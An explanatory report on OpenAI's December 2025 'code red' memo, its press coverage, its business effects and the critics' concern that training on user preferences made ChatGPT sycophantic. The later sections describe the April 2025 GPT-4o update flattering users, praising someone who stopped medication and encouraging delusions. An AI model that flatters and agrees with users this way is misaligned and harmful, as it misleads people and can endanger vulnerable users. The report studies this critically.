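# OpenAI's December 2025 "code red" memo

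## What the memo said and how it was reported

On Monday 1 December 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sent staff a memo declaring a "code red" to improve ChatGPT. A code red is OpenAI's highest level of urgency, under which staff drop lower-priority work for one goal. OpenAI would delay work on advertising, AI agents for shopping and health, and a personal assistant called Pulse. The technology news site The Information reported the memo the same day, and the big news agencies had reported it by Tuesday.

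The memo drew attention partly because of its timing. OpenAI had released ChatGPT almost exactly three years earlier, on 30 November 2022, and Google's management had responded with its own code red. Now OpenAI was under pressure from Google, whose Gemini 3 model, released on 18 November 2025, beat OpenAI's models on several benchmarks, the standard tests of what AI models can do.

### ChatGPT and Gemini in late 2025

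According to an Associated Press report in Newsday, ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at its third birthday, most of them on the free version. OpenAI was valued at $500 billion but made no profit, and it had committed more than $1 trillion to the cloud providers and chipmakers that supply its computing power. It had not yet tried to sell ads on ChatGPT. The Information reported, as relayed in TMTPost's *OpenAI Reportedly Develops 'Garlic' Model as CEO Declares 'Code Red' Against Google*, that OpenAI expected ChatGPT subscriptions to bring in $10 billion in 2025, $20 billion in 2026 and roughly $35 billion in 2027. OpenAI also hoped to raise another $100 billion, which would depend partly on ChatGPT's performance.

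Google put Gemini 3 into much of its product range on launch day, including what it called its fastest deployment ever into Search, according to Goldman's *Sam Altman declares ‘Code Red’ as Google’s Gemini surges* (2025). The model set a record on MathArena Apex, a benchmark of very hard questions from recent mathematics contests, and beat its competitors on several programming tests, SiliconANGLE reported in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman reportedly declares ‘code red’* (2025). It was also the first model to score above 1500 on LMArena, a public leaderboard that ranks models by users' votes between pairs of anonymous answers. Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, wrote on X that after two hours with Gemini 3 he was "not going back" to ChatGPT. Altman also used X to congratulate Google on a "great model", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Hits the Panic Button as Sam Altman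 Declares ‘Code Red’*.

The way Google achieved its scores may have worried OpenAI as much as the scores themselves. Stephanie Palazzolo, a reporter at The Information, argued in *Why OpenAI Should Worry About Google's Pretraining Prowess* that the gains came from pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns from web pages and other broad data. OpenAI had recently struggled with that phase. OpenAI also faced competition from Anthropic, another leading AI developer, which had released Claude Opus 4.5 the week before the memo and reported that the model outperformed Gemini 3 on several coding benchmarks.

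Several accounts of the code red compare ChatGPT's 800 million users with Gemini's 650 million, which was up from 450 million in July. However, ChatGPT's figure is weekly and Gemini's is monthly. A service's monthly count is normally larger than its weekly count because it includes people who do not use the service every week. ChatGPT's monthly audience must therefore have been above 800 million, and Gemini's weekly audience was very probably well below 650 million, so the gap on a like-for-like basis was wider than 150 million. Google announced the 650 million figure in October, before it released Gemini 3, so a more likely cause of the rise is Nano Banana, the popular image generator it had released in August.

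Web traffic allows a fairer comparison, since one firm measures both services in the same way. *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* (Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford, 2025) cites preliminary November figures from the analytics company SimilarWeb. Gemini's website had 1.351 billion visits, 14.3% more than in October. ChatGPT's had 5.844 billion, over four times as many, but this was below the 6 billion it had reached in October and was its second monthly decline of the year. The decline was small, and if October's total was close to 6 billion, visits per day did not fall, because November is a day shorter. App downloads were closer. The research firm Sensor Tower counted 93 million for ChatGPT in October and 73 million for Gemini.

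OpenAI's position looked weaker among businesses. Kahn and colleagues also cite a report by the investment firm Menlo Ventures that gave Anthropic 40% of the enterprise market, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. OpenAI disputes these figures and points out that Menlo invests in Anthropic. Taken together, the consumer and enterprise figures suggest that OpenAI still had a large lead with consumers, but that a rival was growing much faster.

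### What Altman asked for

"We are at a critical time for ChatGPT," Altman wrote in the line most outlets quoted. His complaint was mainly about the product. According to the Wall Street Journal's summary, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Declares ‘Code Red’ Alert in Face of Increasing Google Gemini Threat* reproduces, he asked for work on ChatGPT's day-to-day experience: better personalization, more speed and reliability, and the ability to answer a wider range of questions.

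The Information's list, as TMTPost relays it, overlaps with the Journal's but adds image generation and "model behavior". Google had just released Nano Banana Pro, an image generation upgrade that could put readable text inside pictures. "Model behavior" means how the chatbot responds to people, and the aim was to do better in public rankings such as LMArena. The list also includes reducing "overrefusals", cases in which ChatGPT turns down a harmless question. This may well be what the Journal paraphrased as answering a wider range of questions. If so, the goal was at least partly to make the chatbot less cautious, although the Journal's wording suggests making it more knowledgeable.

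Altman set up a daily call for the people responsible for improving ChatGPT and encouraged temporary transfers between teams. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources described the same measures, saying OpenAI was asking some employees who worked on advertising, agents and shopping to spend more time on ChatGPT and join calls with its team.

The delayed work included several possible sources of new income for OpenAI, the most important of which was advertising. OpenAI had not publicly acknowledged any plan to sell ads, but The Information, citing one unnamed person with knowledge of the plans, reported that it was already testing several kinds, including ads tied to online shopping. Gizmodo's *OpenAI’s ‘Code Red’ Crisis Memo Teases New Model and Ads in ChatGPT* offers some independent support, reporting that an engineer, Tibor Blaho, had found references to ads in the code of a test version of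 ChatGPT's Android app the week before. OpenAI also delayed its shopping and health agents, which were meant to carry out tasks for users in those areas, and Pulse, which prepares personalized reports. OpenAI was losing money, so its decision to put off several possible sources of revenue suggests that Altman took the threat to ChatGPT seriously.

Altman also told staff that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model (one that works through a problem in steps before it answers) the following week, and that it was "ahead of" Gemini 3 in internal evaluations. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. In early December, however, OpenAI had not published those evaluations, and the Journal's sources did not specify which tasks the model was better at. Altman thought a stronger model would not be enough, because the ChatGPT "experience" needed more work.

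The label comes from a three-step scale of yellow, orange and red. ChatGPT had been under a code orange since October, when, according to the New York Times, executives set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% before the end of the year. The December memo therefore escalated an effort already under way. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told Bloomberg later that month that the company had declared code reds before and used them for "this focusing effort on one particular topic" (*OpenAI Has Declared ‘Code Red’ Multiple Times, Executive Says*, 2025). Invezz's *OpenAI raises code red* (2025) overstates the label's meaning when it describes code red as reserved for existential threats.

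### How the memo became public

Palazzolo and her colleague Erin Woo broke the story at The Information, which credited them in its weekend newsletter, *What Happens At 'Code Red' OpenAI*. Reuters reported it the same Monday in a short item, *Sam Altman Declares Need for Urgent Fixes to ChatGPT* (Christy, 2025), which attributes everything to The Information. The Wall Street Journal also viewed the memo and published its own account.

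Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) draws partly on people familiar with the matter. One of them said Altman had called for a "surge", a word that does not appear in the other accounts. The full story, which ran on NDTV's site as *OpenAI CEO Urges 'Code Red' ChatGPT Push, Reveals Internal Memo*, credits The Information and the Journal for most of the memo's details. It also states that Altman did not say exactly which fixes should come first or why, which seems inconsistent with the lists of priorities in the other two accounts. Perhaps Bloomberg's sources did not remember the whole memo, or perhaps the lists were less definite than the summaries suggest.

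Most other coverage repeated these three outlets' reporting. The Associated Press cited the Journal, while AFP's *OpenAI declares ChatGPT 'code red' over stiff competition* (2025) cited both the Journal and The Information. The list of delayed projects in this coverage comes from two newsrooms that read the same memo, with partial support from Bloomberg's sources, so its repetition elsewhere is not independent confirmation.

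No outlet appears to have published the full memo. The reports quote only a few of Altman's own words, including "code red", the sentence about a critical time, and "ahead of". Reporters paraphrased the priorities and the delays, and an unnamed person relayed the word "surge". This limits what readers can infer from omissions in the coverage. For example, none of these accounts mentions an instruction about safety testing, but a reporter summarizing a memo about product priorities could easily have left one out.

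OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, posted on X late on Monday that the company's focus was to make ChatGPT more capable and "even more intuitive and personal". This matches the reported priorities, though he did not mention the memo. Within three weeks, executives were discussing the code red openly. Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's applications business, explained its purpose to reporters on a call about GPT-5.2, and Chen did the same in his Bloomberg interview. There is no real doubt that the code red happened, but the memo's exact wording and emphasis are uncertain.

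### Errors in later accounts

The most common mistake is to merge the code red memo with an earlier one. In the earlier memo, Altman warned staff that Google's progress could "create some temporary economic headwinds for our company" and said he expected "the vibes out there to be rough for a bit", according to The Information, as quoted by The Decoder. The Information was discussing that memo on its daily video show by 21 November, ten days before the code red, in an episode titled *Sam Altman’s Warning About Google*. Search Engine Journal attributes the "headwinds" phrase to the code red memo. So do Kahn and colleagues in Fortune, although Goldman had distinguished the two memos in the same magazine two weeks earlier.

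Altman first warned staff to expect a financially difficult period and only later changed their priorities in response. Treating the two as one event makes the code red look like a sudden reaction.

Some reports also get dates wrong. Goldman places the "rough vibes" memo in the week before the code red, which is too late, given the 21 November broadcast. SiliconANGLE says The Information published its report on Tuesday 2 December, but Reuters had already relayed it on Monday. The code red memo itself dates from Monday 1 December, the date Bloomberg, the Associated Press and AFP all give.

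OpenAI did not cancel the delayed projects. Invezz wrote that they were "paused indefinitely", but accounts closer to the memo describe only a delay, and SiliconANGLE states that Altman intended to postpone the work rather than scrap it. OpenAI later told Fortune that it planned to end the code red in late January 2026, which also suggests that the pause was not indefinite.

OpenAI had launched Pulse in September 2025 as a preview for subscribers to its most expensive individual plan, though several reports describe it as if it were unreleased. Search Engine Journal more carefully says that the memo delayed "improvements to ChatGPT Pulse". People who already had the preview were waiting for a better version, and everyone else was waiting for a wider release.

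## OpenAI's case that this was a routine exercise in focus

OpenAI's leaders described the code red as an ordinary way to focus the company. Altman explained this most fully in a Big Technology podcast interview on 16 December 2025, which Kantrowitz (2025) published two days later as *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s Plan to Win, AI Personalization, Infrastructure Math*. He called code reds "relatively low stakes, somewhat frequent" and said they had usually lasted six or eight weeks. He guessed that OpenAI would declare them "once maybe twice a year for a long time", which PC Gamer's *Sam Altman says Google is 'still a huge threat'* also quotes.

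Altman said OpenAI had also declared a code red earlier in 2025 over DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap, capable models had surprised the industry that January. Kahn and colleagues add that Anthropic's Claude had prompted one too. This fits what Mark Chen told Bloomberg about earlier code reds, though outsiders cannot check how those compared in scale with December's.

### The argument for acting early

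Altman compared a new competitor to a pandemic. He said that acting at the start of an outbreak is worth much more than acting later, but that most people do too little early on and then panic. On this view, a company should respond to a threat before it knows how serious the threat is, and should expect some false alarms. Kahn and colleagues report that Altman also put the idea more bluntly: "You just don't let any competitor get oxygen."

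The analogy makes most sense if people rarely switch chatbots once they have settled on one, a point Altman also made in the interview. He said that personalization is "extremely sticky" and that someone who has had one very good experience with ChatGPT, such as help with a medical problem that doctors had missed, tends to stay. If so, users lost in the first months after a rival's release may be hard to win back. But the analogy also makes a code red hard to judge afterwards, because if the rival's growth fades, the early response may have worked or may never have been necessary.

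By mid-December Altman thought the threat was smaller than it had looked. He told CNBC that Gemini 3 had "less of an impact on our metrics than maybe we feared" (Keegan, *Altman: Gemini 3 had less of an impact than we had feared*). He repeated the point to Kantrowitz but added "so far". Google's model had been out for only about a month, and Altman did not give the metrics. He also had a reason to sound calm, because OpenAI wanted to raise a lot of money.

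### The argument for doing fewer things

Other executives talked less about Google and more about how many things OpenAI was doing. Fidji Simo told reporters that a code red signals that the company wants "to marshal resources in one particular area" and helps it decide what can wait. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, described it at a Fortune conference on 9 December as "a way of forcing company focus". Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI COO Brad Lightcap says ‘code red’ will force the company to focus*, reports that he presented it as something many businesses do from time to time. Lightcap said, "For a company that's doing a bazillion things, it's actually quite refreshing."

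An employee who worked on ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding products likewise told Kahn and colleagues that the company had been getting distracted and that the mood was focused but not panicked. This account is more useful than the executives' statements because the employee spoke anonymously and had less reason to reassure investors. However, as someone who worked on ChatGPT, the employee also stood to gain resources.

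The case for the code red is that OpenAI had started more projects than it could do well, and that its users would gain more from a better ChatGPT than from several half-finished additions. Altman said that Gemini 3, like DeepSeek before it, had exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's products and strategy, and that the company was fixing them quickly. The clearest example is the new image model that OpenAI released on the day of the interview in response to Google's Nano Banana.

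Simo later described the code red as narrow. She told Heath (2026), in *OpenAI's Fidji Simo on ads in ChatGPT and ending the Code Red*, that it involved the people working on ChatGPT and product research, but not the long-term research under Altman. But the Financial Times, citing ten current and former employees, reported that OpenAI was moving resources from long-term research to ChatGPT and that senior staff had left as it did so. Gülen (2026), in *“Code Red” memo triggers strategic reorganization at OpenAI*, summarizes that report and names Jerry Tworek among those who left. Tworek was the research vice president who led development of o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model. Both accounts could be accurate if resources were already shifting before the code red.

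### When the delayed work came back

If the code red was a short exercise in focus, the delayed projects should have returned fairly soon. Health and advertising did.

| Date | Event | Days after the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | OpenAI releases a new image model | 15 |
| 7 January 2026 | OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Health | 37 |
| 16 January | OpenAI announces advertising in ChatGPT | 46 |
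| 26 January | Eight weeks since the memo, the planned length of the code red | 56 |
| 6 February | Altman tells staff that monthly growth is above 10% again | 67 |
| 9 February | OpenAI starts testing ads in the US | 70 |
| 6 March | Heath reports that the code red has ended | 95 |

ChatGPT Health is a separate space in ChatGPT where users can ask health questions and connect their medical records. It may not be the health agent that Altman had postponed, since an agent would carry out tasks. But it shows that OpenAI's work on health did not stop for long.

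Simo announced advertising in ChatGPT on 16 January, according to Goldman's *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins* (2026), and the test began on 9 February for adults in the US who used the free version or Go, the $8-a-month plan. By 11 August, ads had also launched in the United Kingdom, Mexico, Brazil, Japan and South Korea, according to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026).

OpenAI had never given a launch date for ads, so the exact delay caused by the memo is unknown. Ads had not launched by 1 December, so the memo cannot have delayed the test by more than 70 days, and the real delay was probably shorter. Some staff must have been working on ads during the code red, because OpenAI announced them, with a set of principles and a description of how they would look, ten days before the planned eight weeks were over.

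The delay also cost OpenAI little. OpenAI expected "low billions" of dollars from ads in 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited by Goldman. Ten weeks is about a fifth of a year, so the delay probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars at most. OpenAI still moved before Google, which had said two days before the announcement that it had no plans for ads in the Gemini app. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said OpenAI's move felt early, according to Axios' *OpenAI tests ads in ChatGPT*.

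The code red lasted longer than OpenAI had planned. The company intended to end it in late January with a second big product update, and said that even those eight weeks were longer than usual because of the holidays. In an interview recorded on 6 February, Simo told Heath that it was still on and that she hoped a new model would end it soon. On 6 March, Heath (2026), in *Liz Reid on where Google Search ends and Gemini begins*, reported that OpenAI had ended it. Makwana (2026), in *OpenAI ends ‘Code Red’; ChatGPT Adult Mode put on hold again*, summarizes Heath as reporting that it ended after GPT-5.4 was released that week. OpenAI does not seem to have announced the end publicly, so early March is the best available date.

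That makes nearly 14 weeks, against the six to eight that Altman had called normal. (Makwana's "nearly four months" is too long.) Running almost six weeks past the upper end of that range made the code red less routine than Altman suggested, though OpenAI had relaxed it well before the end by bringing back ads. OpenAI also did not resume everything when the code red ended. That same week, it again postponed an "adult mode" for ChatGPT, saying that it had higher priorities, including the model's intelligence and personality.

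### Whether ChatGPT recovered

On 6 February Altman told staff on Slack that ChatGPT was "back to exceeding 10% monthly growth". CNBC saw the message, and Reuters' *OpenAI CEO says ChatGPT back to over 10% monthly growth, CNBC reports* (2026) relayed it three days later. Business Today (2026) linked the recovery to the code red. The timing fits that link, and "back to" implies that growth had been slower. It is unclear whether Altman meant the number of users or how much they used ChatGPT.

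Even if the figure is right, there are several other possible causes:

- OpenAI had been trying to raise ChatGPT's daily use since the code orange in October, and Simo said that GPT-5.2 had been in development for months. Some of the improvement would have come without the memo.

- Interest in OpenAI's other products was rising. The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is growing again, plans new model this week* reports Altman's statement that Codex, the company's coding tool, had grown by about 50% in a week, after a new model and a new desktop app.

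- The whole market was growing. Gemini passed 750 million monthly users by the end of 2025, according to Aimuengheuwa (2026), in *Altman Tells Staff ChatGPT Growth is Back Above 10%*, about 100 million more than in October.

- Students and office workers come back from their holidays in January, which probably raises use of any chatbot that helps with homework or office tasks.

ChatGPT could also lose market share while still growing. The day before Altman's message, Nolan (2026), in *ChatGPT’s market share is slipping as Google and rivals close the gap*, reported tracking data that showed Gemini and other rivals narrowing ChatGPT's lead in both app and web use. In April, Berber Jin of the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had missed an internal goal of 1 billion weekly users by the end of 2025.

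The fast growth did not last, at least in users. At 10% a month, 800 million weekly users would have become about 2.5 billion in a year. OpenAI reported 1.2 billion in December 2026, or growth of roughly 3.4% a month since the memo. ChatGPT still added to its very large audience, so the code red clearly did not fail, but the evidence that it caused a lasting recovery is weak.

### The objection that OpenAI defended the wrong product

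Those who criticize the code red on business grounds agree that OpenAI needed to focus, but think it focused on the wrong thing. Most ChatGPT users pay nothing, whereas businesses buy AI in large volumes, and Anthropic was well ahead in that market according to a disputed estimate by Menlo Ventures.

In reply to Menlo, OpenAI pointed out that the firm is an Anthropic investor. It also told Fortune that more than a million business customers used its tools, and it had just published a survey in which enterprise use of its models had more than doubled in a year in many countries outside the US. Neither figure is much evidence of market share, because a company can double its business while a rival triples its own. Kahn and colleagues also note that the survey did not give the total number of customers or what they spent.

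Lightcap said at the Fortune conference that OpenAI had ChatGPT for office teams and programming interfaces for developers but lacked products in between, such as coding assistants that employees can direct and that work deep inside a company's systems. Coding tools were Anthropic's strongest area.

Altman answered that consumers come first because they bring businesses with them. He told Kantrowitz that people who know ChatGPT from home want to use it at work, and that OpenAI's sales to developers had grown faster in 2025 than ChatGPT had. A former OpenAI researcher also linked the two markets, telling Fortune that OpenAI would lose its developer business as well as its subscribers if Google's models became clearly better. A code red that improved the underlying models would therefore help with businesses too.

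Events in 2026 supported the critics. In August, TIME published Heath (2026), *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot*, based on long interviews with the company's leaders. Anthropic's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a full year) had passed $65 billion, compared with about $40 billion for OpenAI, according to the article and ThePrint's report on it. Altman told TIME, "We clearly had some missteps as a company." He said that OpenAI had fallen behind where it wanted to be in product direction and pretraining, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset*.

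By then OpenAI had begun closing side projects, including the Sora video app, the Atlas browser and its partnership with Disney, and moving resources to Codex. In July its business revenue exceeded its consumer revenue for the first time. Two of the abandoned projects had looked promising during the code red. OpenAI announced the Disney deal ten days after the memo, and Altman told Kantrowitz that the browser could help protect OpenAI from competitors.

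This supports Lightcap's view that OpenAI was doing too much, and suggests that the code red did not cut enough. It does not show that the code red made OpenAI lose its lead with businesses, because Menlo's figures came out within weeks of the memo and, if they are right, Anthropic was already ahead. Codex also grew quickly during the code red. The more defensible criticism is that Altman treated Google as the main threat when Anthropic was about to do more damage to OpenAI's revenue.

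OpenAI's finances in late 2026 are strong by most standards but below its own targets. Jin reported in April that the company had missed several monthly revenue targets early in the year. Gene Munster, whose investment firm holds a stake in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that it was unclear whether these were ordinary projections or stretch targets, and that revenue was probably doubling each year. By the end of November, annualized revenue was about $50 billion, nearly 20% below the fourth-quarter target, which implies a target of a little over $60 billion. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and is struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round.

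On 3 December 2026, a year and two days after the code red memo, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff in a memo that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", meaning expected future revenue converted to its present value. He told them to consider a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and to stop chasing "proxy metrics" such as weekly users, which "require a second step to turn into revenue". This nearly reverses Altman's priorities in 2025, when he took people off revenue projects to protect ChatGPT's audience. The change partly reflects OpenAI's plan to go public in 2027, and does not necessarily mean that the earlier choice was a mistake.

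OpenAI responded to reports of slow sales by saying that its annualized enterprise revenue had doubled in the third quarter and its advertising business was growing fast. It still wants more weekly users. It has 1.2 billion, of whom 100 million pay for a subscription, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI冲刺IPO* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's report. Advertising is the main way to earn money from most of the others, but Altman had postponed it to keep them.

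## The critics' case that competition pushed ChatGPT toward pleasing its users

Critics worried more about how OpenAI planned to improve ChatGPT than about the code red itself. About a week after the memo, the Wall Street Journal reported in a second story on it that Altman wanted "better use of user signals", meaning data on which answers ChatGPT's users prefer (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025, *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*). Tangermann, in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*, quotes another line from the memo: "we should be at the top of things like LM [A]rena."

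In April 2025, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that gave users' feedback more influence over training. The update made ChatGPT so sycophantic (inclined to flatter people and agree with them) that OpenAI withdrew it within days. The critics feared that competition with Google would lead OpenAI to repeat the mistake.

Tangermann goes too far in writing that Altman wanted user signals "instead of" review by human professionals, since OpenAI says it balances user feedback with expert review. "Better use" could mean either giving users' preferences more weight or interpreting them more carefully than OpenAI did in April.

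### How user signals train a model

OpenAI's internal name for the method is LUPO, or "local user preference optimization", according to Schechner and colleagues. In outline it works like this:

1. ChatGPT shows a user two answers to the same question.
2. The user picks one.
3. OpenAI collects many such choices, which show what kinds of answer users tend to prefer.
4. In later training, OpenAI rewards the model for answers of those kinds, so that it gives them more often.

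The last step is a form of reinforcement learning, which OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The model writes answers to a prompt, and OpenAI scores them, then adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score combines several "reward signals", such as whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The model's behavior depends on how much weight each signal has.

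Users' choices contain a lot of useful information, because people usually dislike answers that are wrong or hard to follow. But they also like being told they are right. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites a 2023 Anthropic study that found that models trained to predict human preferences sometimes score a well-written answer that confirms a misconception higher than an accurate one that corrects it.

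Training can also turn a slight preference into a strong habit. Suppose users prefer the more flattering of two answers 54 times in 100. A model trained only to win these comparisons would learn to flatter nearly always, not 54% of the time, because the flattering answer is more likely to win each one. Other reward signals can prevent this, but only if they have enough weight.

### What an LMArena rating means

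LMArena, which now calls itself Arena, runs much the same comparison in public. It uses a statistical method called a Bradley-Terry model, mentioned in Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, to turn visitors' votes into ratings. If one model is *d* points ahead of another, the probability that a voter prefers it (leaving out ties) is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In November 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had 1492 points and GPT-5.1, on its high reasoning setting, had 1461, according to a copy of Arena's table in the forum post *Sam Altman's Code Red*. Gemini had scored above 1500 at launch, but ratings shift as more votes come in. A 31-point lead gives P = 1/(1 + 10^(−31/400)), or about 0.54, so voters preferred Google's model in about 54 of 100 comparisons. Someone who tried both models on a few questions would probably not notice the difference.

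OpenAI's position looked worse than this in the rankings. It was first in August, with GPT-5 scoring 1463, but had fallen to fifth by November with almost the same score because models from Google, xAI and Anthropic had passed it.

LMArena and LUPO measure nearly the same thing, which is the answer people prefer when they have just read two. Neither measures whether the advice was good, or what happens to someone who talks to a chatbot for hours every day. Arena corrects for some biases, such as a tendency in some of its 2026 data to favor the answer on the left. Flattery is harder to correct for because it is part of the answer people vote on.

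### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's staff had disagreed for years about how much popularity should matter. In early 2023 the company began tracking how often people used ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who now runs the product, told the New York Times that the tracking was controversial because researchers cared about impressive demonstrations and did not see why usage mattered. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that by April 2025 the rate at which users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure.

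Schechner and colleagues describe the code red as Altman taking sides in a similar dispute, putting ChatGPT's mass appeal ahead of more ambitious projects, including artificial general intelligence (AI that is generally smarter than humans). It is unclear how much the code red itself affected long-term research.

For the April update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, engineers made many candidate versions and kept a handful that did best on tests of intelligence and safety. They tried these on some users. People preferred the answers from a version known internally as HH, and those who used it were more likely to return the next day. But Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and praised people too much. OpenAI released it anyway, completing the rollout on 25 April.

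Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that some expert testers felt the model was slightly off, but that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the Model Behavior team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. That discussion may not have been part of formal testing, but either way, OpenAI trusted the user data over its own staff, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

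Users noticed the problem immediately. When one jokingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Georgetown Law describes a more worrying reply, in which ChatGPT praised a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. OpenAI changed the model's instructions that Sunday night and began withdrawing the update on Monday.

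OpenAI said that several changes had each looked helpful alone but together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of the changes was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings differ from LUPO's paired comparisons but have the same weakness. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

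In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later said it would test for sycophancy before releases, which it had not been doing, although Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022. It also committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behavior even when the user data looked good.

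These were sensible changes, but Georgetown Law pointed out in July that OpenAI had not published technical details of its fixes, so outsiders could not check them. Going back to the previous version did not solve the problem. That version, GG, dated from late March, and Altman said the last couple of updates had been too sycophantic. OpenAI kept GG because it was better at math, science and coding than the version before it.

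The personalization that the memo asked for could also make ChatGPT more sycophantic, because remembering earlier conversations lets it learn what a person believes and would like to hear. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. Personalization also helps to keep users, so OpenAI has a strong reason to develop it even if the risk is poorly understood.

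### Vulnerable users and the October code orange

The effects of a flattering chatbot were serious for some people. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. By late November 2025, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death lawsuits. One came from the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in April. ChatGPT had sometimes suggested he call a crisis line, but had also discouraged him from telling his family how he felt.

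In 2020, two years before ChatGPT, OpenAI policy researcher Gretchen Krueger tested how the company's language model responded to questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and found that it sometimes gave disturbing, detailed guidance. She told the Times that training chatbots to keep people coming back was risky, and that some of the harm had been foreseen.

The number of these crises that ChatGPT caused is disputed, because people who are becoming unwell may use a chatbot more as a result. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, but these problems may also have led them to use ChatGPT more. OpenAI also estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. That would be 560,000 people out of 800 million, but some of them would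 have had symptoms anyway.

The conversations are better evidence that ChatGPT made things worse. For example, it told a corporate recruiter in Toronto that he had invented a formula that would break the internet, and advised him to warn national security agencies. He might have had such ideas without ChatGPT, but a good adviser would have questioned them.

OpenAI did make ChatGPT safer over the following months. GPT-5, which became the default model in August, flattered users less and pushed back against delusions. OpenAI updated it in October to recognize distress better, and said it now gave 65% fewer responses that broke the company's mental-health guidance. OpenAI measured this itself, and the percentage does not show how many bad responses remained.

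Outside tests also found improvement, however. Psychiatrists at Stanford, working with the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems, although it missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. The MIT lab also found a significant improvement but said the model still handled feelings of addiction to chatbots poorly.

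Some users disliked the safer model and said it felt cold. That October, Turley declared a code orange for ChatGPT, one of at least two at OpenAI in 2025. He told staff that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the safer version was not connecting with users. The alert's goals included the 5% target for daily users.

This is the best evidence the critics have. Turley was writing to his own staff, and he linked competition directly to dissatisfaction with a safer model. Still, a chatbot can become friendlier without agreeing with people's delusions, and OpenAI was also tightening some of its rules. According to its *Model Release Notes*, on 27 October it extended the guidance in its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave, to cover signs of delusions and mania, and added a section discouraging emotional reliance on ChatGPT.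 The company seems to have wanted a chatbot that was both safer and more popular, and it is unclear what it would have done where those aims conflicted.

Jim Steyer, the head of Common Sense Media, argued that social media companies had damaged people's mental health by putting engagement first, and that AI companies risked doing the same. OpenAI says that it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return as a sign that ChatGPT is useful.

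The comparison with social media was imperfect in December 2025 because ChatGPT had no ads. Social media companies earn more from advertising when people stay longer, whereas each extra message from a free user cost OpenAI money. The company wanted people to come back, but had less reason to want long conversations. That difference shrank when OpenAI began testing ads in February 2026.

### What OpenAI changed after the memo

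If the critics were right, ChatGPT should have become more flattering after December. GPT-5.2 is a poor test of this because its development began well before the memo. *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) presented it as a model for professional work, and some users found it even colder than its predecessors. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, reports that these users partly blamed the extra guardrails, which discouraged the kind of relationships they had formed with GPT-4o.

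The updates that followed are more informative:

| Date in 2026 | Change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| 10 January | GPT-5.2 Thinking spends less time on each answer by default, because users prefer faster responses |
| 22 January | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more conversational |
| 10 February | GPT-5.2 Instant becomes more "measured and grounded" in tone |
| 13 February | OpenAI retires GPT-4o |
| 3 March | GPT-5.3 Instant refuses less and gives fewer warnings |
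| 16 March | GPT-5.3 Instant uses fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |

Users' preferences influenced these changes, but they did not always make ChatGPT more flattering. In *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the previous model could seem "cringe" and make unwarranted assumptions about people's emotions. When someone asked why they couldn't find love in San Francisco, GPT-5.2 Instant began by assuring them they were not broken. OpenAI considered this unhelpful and trained the new model to get to the point. The March changes to teasers also removed a way of keeping people talking.

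OpenAI's example of the improved answer is still rather flattering. It says that dating in San Francisco is harder for "high-quality people" and that the user "might not be the problem", although the question gave no evidence either way. One example proves little about how the model usually behaves, but OpenAI chose this one to show an improvement.

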